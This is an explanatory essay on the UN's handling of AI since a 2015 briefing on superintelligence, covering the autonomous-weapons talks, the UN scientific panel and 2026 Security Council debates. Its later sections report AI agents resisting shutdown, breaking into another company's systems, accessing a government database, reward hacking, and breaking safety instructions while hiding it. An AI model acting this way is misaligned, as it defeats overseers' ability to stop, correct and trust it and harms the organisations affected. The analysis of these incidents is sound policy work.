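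The evidence on Etzioni's doubt about productive work is more mixed. In the Open Philanthropy interview, Bostrom recommended the work of Paul Christiano, a young researcher studying AI systems that act in ways their overseers would approve of. Christiano later helped develop a method of training AI on people's preferences, which companies then used for their chatbots. The method resembles the approach Bostrom favored in his TED talk, in which a machine learns what people want without anyone having to write it all down. So at least some early work was useful, even though it began years before anyone had built the systems that needed it.

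But training on approval has not solved the control problem. People can approve only of what they can see and understand, so a system may learn to produce answers that only look right. Nobody has shown that the method would keep working on a machine far more capable than its overseers. Bostrom identified this gap in 2015 when he said that a machine's values must hold up in situations nobody can easily check. He called the problem unsolved, and it still was in 2026, when much more capable systems were in use.

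### What the speakers proposed later

Bostrom and two Oxford colleagues, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, set out a fuller view of policy in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), which they revised until 2018 and published in a 2020 book. The paper assumes that superintelligence might arrive this century, without arguing that it will, and asks what governments with very different politics would all have more reason to want if it did.

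Their answers go well beyond the recommendations at the UN. They warn that developers racing to be first might spend less on safety and refuse to wait for tests. They also want drastic measures to be available in case nothing milder would prevent a catastrophe. These could include intensive global surveillance, or a single authority able to impose its decisions on the whole world. They do not explain in the paper how to stop such an authority from becoming a danger, though they recognise that automated surveillance could help a regime hold on to power without public support.

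Bostrom and colleagues also gave the common good principle a firmer basis by arguing that a village girl who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she share the benefits. They calculated that paying every person on Earth $40,000 a year would take 5% of world output if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. The arithmetic is correct for the population at the time, but the growth is pure supposition, and the calculation doesn't address who would make the owners of the machines pay.

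Tegmark has moved towards binding law. In February 2026, responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War, he said that people's safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and called on lawmakers to write red lines into law. His institute had gone further in October 2025, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York at which ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such weapons are a separate problem from superintelligence, but Bostrom's 2015 recommendations did not include a treaty.

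The two approaches differ most over delay. Bostrom and colleagues considered fast progress desirable, provided it was safe, because people alive today would otherwise miss the benefits. They thought superintelligence might lead to medicine that frees people from ageing, so anyone who cares about their own or their family's survival would have a reason to want it soon. On that reasoning, a ban with no fixed end would let people die who might otherwise have been saved. Their drastic measures did include strictly suppressing dangerous technology, but only to prevent a catastrophe. The institute's statement calls for a ban first, to be lifted only when developers can satisfy both scientists and the public.

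## Whether this was the UN's business: its work on AI before and since

Some people at UN Headquarters that month were asking states for a treaty to ban or restrict lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Bostrom did not ask the delegates for a treaty. States already had a forum for discussing autonomous weapons and a date for their next decision on them, but they had neither for superintelligence.

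### The weapons debate of October 2015

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. France began the discussion in 2014, and experts met informally that year and again in April 2015. The Dutch delegation thought the two years had answered some questions and raised new ones. Diplomats had not yet agreed on how to define an autonomous weapon or "meaningful human control", roughly the idea that a person must have a real say in decisions to attack. On 13 November 2015 the treaty's members would decide whether to keep talking.

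Before that decision, states used the First Committee to say what they wanted. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015), at least 32 states and five groups of states had raised autonomous weapons by 31 October, compared with 23 states in 2014 and 16 in 2013. The campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, so it had an interest in a high count, but it published extracts from the statements that anyone can check. A few states mentioned the weapons only briefly. Lebanon, for instance, included them in a list with armed drones, cyberspace and outer space. Most states asked for more talks under the CCW, and several wanted a formal group of government experts that could make recommendations. Cuba favored a binding ban before anyone used such weapons.

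Some of the statements resembled what was said at the briefing. On 9 October, China warned that the military use of new technology threatened "the security and even the survival of mankind", but it was referring to an arms race. Austria conceded that autonomous weapons might seem a distant threat but said that technology was moving fast, much as people worried about superintelligence answered their own critics. Algeria feared that terrorist groups would use the weapons, a concern close to UNICRI's. The extracts don't link these remarks to the meeting of 7 October.

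Two side events also dealt with autonomous weapons. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held the first on 9 October. In its invitation, *Cyber and autonomous weapons* (2015), UNIDIR asked how anyone would know that such a weapon was operating as programmed if an enemy could hack, jam or reprogram it. This question also concerns control, but the danger is that an enemy takes over the machine, whereas Bostrom worried about what the machine itself would pursue.

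Costa Rica and the campaign held the other event on 20 October. The speakers included Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had helped draft an open letter that July calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The programme, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Addressing Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), shows that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute was also involved in this debate. The institute hosted the letter on its website, and in June it had awarded a grant for research on meaningful human control to Heather Roff and the organisation Article 36. Roff spoke at the UNIDIR event, and Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, spoke on the 20th. The institute was therefore already supporting work on autonomous weapons when Tegmark went to New York to talk about a more distant problem.

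### The case for putting weapons first

Diplomats had good reasons for this priority. Mexico acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, but armed drones did, and states could see where the technology was heading. Nobody knew how to make the advances that superintelligence would require, or when to expect them.

States could also apply existing law to autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Mexico argued that autonomous weapons could not reliably meet those requirements and would therefore already be illegal. A government that disagreed could argue from the same law. No comparable body of law covered how to build an intelligent machine. The likely builders were companies and universities, whereas armed forces answer directly to the governments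 that would sign a weapons treaty.

Later events support the judgement that the harm was near. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council that his country's conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another. He was speaking for one side, and states still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. But ten years earlier Mexico could say that no such weapons existed.

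Having a forum has not been enough to produce a treaty, and in September 2026 ministers were still calling for negotiations to begin. The 2015 debate is therefore a better argument for where diplomats should have directed their attention than for what the UN could achieve with it.

It is also a poor argument against holding the briefing, which took up only the last part of one meeting. The briefing's weakness was that it was not tied to any agenda item or resolution, so a delegate who found Bostrom convincing had no ongoing committee debate in which to use his argument. The other two side events could not take decisions either, but a delegate who found them convincing could use their arguments in a debate already under way in committee, and again at the CCW in November. Ireland cited the "many side events and briefings" on autonomous weapons as a sign that states recognised the problem.

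### How advanced AI reached the UN's formal bodies

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI nearly eight years after the briefing, under Britain's presidency. Most of the formal steps that followed gave states information or a place to talk.

| Date | Step | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | The Security Council's first meeting on AI | The Council can bind all UN members, but it took no decision |
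| September 2024 | *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI | Make recommendations |
| September 2024 | The Global Digital Compact, which states adopted at a UN summit | Record political commitments that are not legally binding |
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| 1 July 2026 | The scientific panel's preliminary report | Give governments evidence without prescribing policy |
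| 6–7 July 2026 | The first full Global Dialogue, in Geneva | Let states and others discuss AI governance |

The advisory body recommended both the panel and the dialogue but did not propose an international AI agency at that stage. States then committed to the panel in the Compact and negotiated its terms, according to Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and the UN has no power to review or approve their findings. Their work excludes military uses of AI, so autonomous weapons remain a matter for other bodies.

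The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned above all in its *Preliminary Report* that safeguards could not keep pace with what AI can do. It also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that clear evidence may come too late. This concern is almost the reverse of Etzioni's objection in 2015 that the control problem was too remote to think about productively.

The panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. An AI agent completes tasks by taking actions on its own, such as running programs or using websites. The panel added that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Bostrom had told diplomats in 2015 that the control problem was unsolved, and the panel reached a similar conclusion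 about systems well short of superintelligence. Its report also covered education, the economy and child safety.

The briefing came before all of this, but that does not show it caused any of it. The panel traces its origins to resolution 79/325 and the Global Digital Compact. UNICRI included the two professors in its 2016 slides on the UN's AI work, but it had organised their briefing, so the slides are not evidence that the briefing influenced anyone else.

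The timing also counts against a large effect. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), the Assembly's president said at the close of the debate in September 2026 that 128 delegations had addressed AI, up from five in 2022. If only five delegations mentioned AI seven years after the briefing, the briefing had hardly got leaders thinking about it. The release of ChatGPT two months after the 2022 debate is a much more plausible reason for the increase. A delegate may still have remembered Bostrom's talk and acted on it later, but showing that would take a witness or a document.

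### The panel's brief on loss of control

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, a shorter study of a single urgent subject. It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without a person directing each step.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as people no longer being able to dependably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. It does not mention superintelligence, so a system that was worse than people at most things could still qualify by being fast, well hidden or widely copied. The definition is therefore broader than the problem Bostrom described, and governments can test today's systems against it.

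Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. In his view, all three were now present together in a system outside the laboratory.

The panel's mundane lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are improving more slowly than the systems they are meant to contain. Its more serious concern is that agents may acquire their own goals from the way companies now train them, then deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel attributes this partly to reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Bostrom's example of a machine told to make people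 smile has the same structure. If the panel is right, better safeguards would help for now but might fail against agents able to understand and plan around them.

In its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also refused to treat this uncertainty as reassuring, since stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. This seems right, because one incident can show that a kind of failure is possible but is little evidence of how often it will happen or how bad it could get.

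Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had misread the incident, which they considered a familiar failure of secure design and company oversight. They said that words like "cheat" and "willingly" shift the blame from the company to the model, and warned against reading an agent's written reasoning as a sincere account of its motives. In their view, liability for corporate misbehavior is already sufficient grounds for action, without relying on a disputed story about catastrophe.

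Much of this is compatible with the brief. The panel put poor cybersecurity first, and it attributed the agents' behaviour to companies' choices about training, testing and access. A company can be negligent because it runs a system whose behaviour it cannot predict. The disagreement is about remedies. The panel noted that liability law has trouble with advanced AI, because it can be hard to prove what caused a loss or what counts as reasonable care, and because some losses would be too large for one company to pay. Tucker and colleagues have the better argument about ordinary accidents, where a court can make the company pay, but compensation would be little use after a catastrophe.

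If national courts can deal with the problem, governments need less from an international body like the UN. The panel suggested instead that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, the UN's original purpose.

### Who should make the rules

People who want international rules for AI argue mainly that its harms can cross borders. The panel made this point about AI failures, and added that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Australia's prime minister gave an example in New York on 23 September 2026, when he disclosed that an agent from OpenAI, a company that American regulators could supervise, had accessed an Australian government database of health statistics.

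In *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Kawamori interviewed Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the Global Dialogue. Tammsaar pointed out that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, which leaves other governments with many questions. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the scientific panel with Bengio, said that no country could deal with the technology alone and that the UN was the body set up to do it.

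The Security Council heard similar arguments on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls this the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which convened the meeting, argued that the subject concerned the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. UNICRI had made a similar argument about misuse at its own meeting in 2015, but about delivering weapons rather than making them. The speakers in 2026 also discussed loss of control, the other worry raised in 2015.

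Their requests were fairly modest. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring what systems can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quotes Altman as saying that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Altman and Amodei both run companies that such rules would affect, so they had an interest in what the rules would say.

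The United States had set out its opposition a year earlier, on 24 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his country rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare reported. This was a marked change from the previous administration, which left office in January 2025. Under that administration, the United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. When its secretary of state chaired a Council meeting on AI that December, the British diplomat Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

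That administration had not softened its position by late 2026. On 22 September, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The same day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that Trump also announced that his government would now call AI "super intelligence". He applied the term to the whole field, including the chatbots people already use, so it does not have Bostrom's meaning.

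Nothing the UN has set up comes close to centralised control. The panel issues no binding rules, and the Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion. The American objection is to what these bodies might become. At the 2026 meeting, Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That fear has some basis, since France's foreign minister urged states at the same meeting to write rules together within the UN. But it is a weak reason to refuse Bengio's reporting system, which would mostly give governments information they lack. The argument that AI crosses borders supports that kind of sharing more strongly than it supports a single world regulator, because countries could also coordinate their own national laws.

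The United States does not refuse every agreement. The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. But Washington resists permanent institutions. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a White House official said the United States would press the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies at its December 2026 summit.

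Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's position even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But "isolated" is a little too strong, because Russia, though it wants the discussion at the UN, shares some of the American reluctance to let anyone else set the rules. Russia's representative told the Council that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus, Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported.

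Russia's next initiative, a draft resolution on AI governance, divided the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. The committee approved it in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft supports the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can help development. The full Assembly must still vote on committee drafts, and its resolutions on matters like this do not bind states.

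Some of the 57 states that voted against did not oppose a UN role. The European Union objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before states had discussed the substance, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. Many of these governments accept that the UN should discuss AI but disagree about who should steer the discussion. Even if they agreed on that, rules for the most advanced systems would have little effect without the United States and China, where the leading developers are based.
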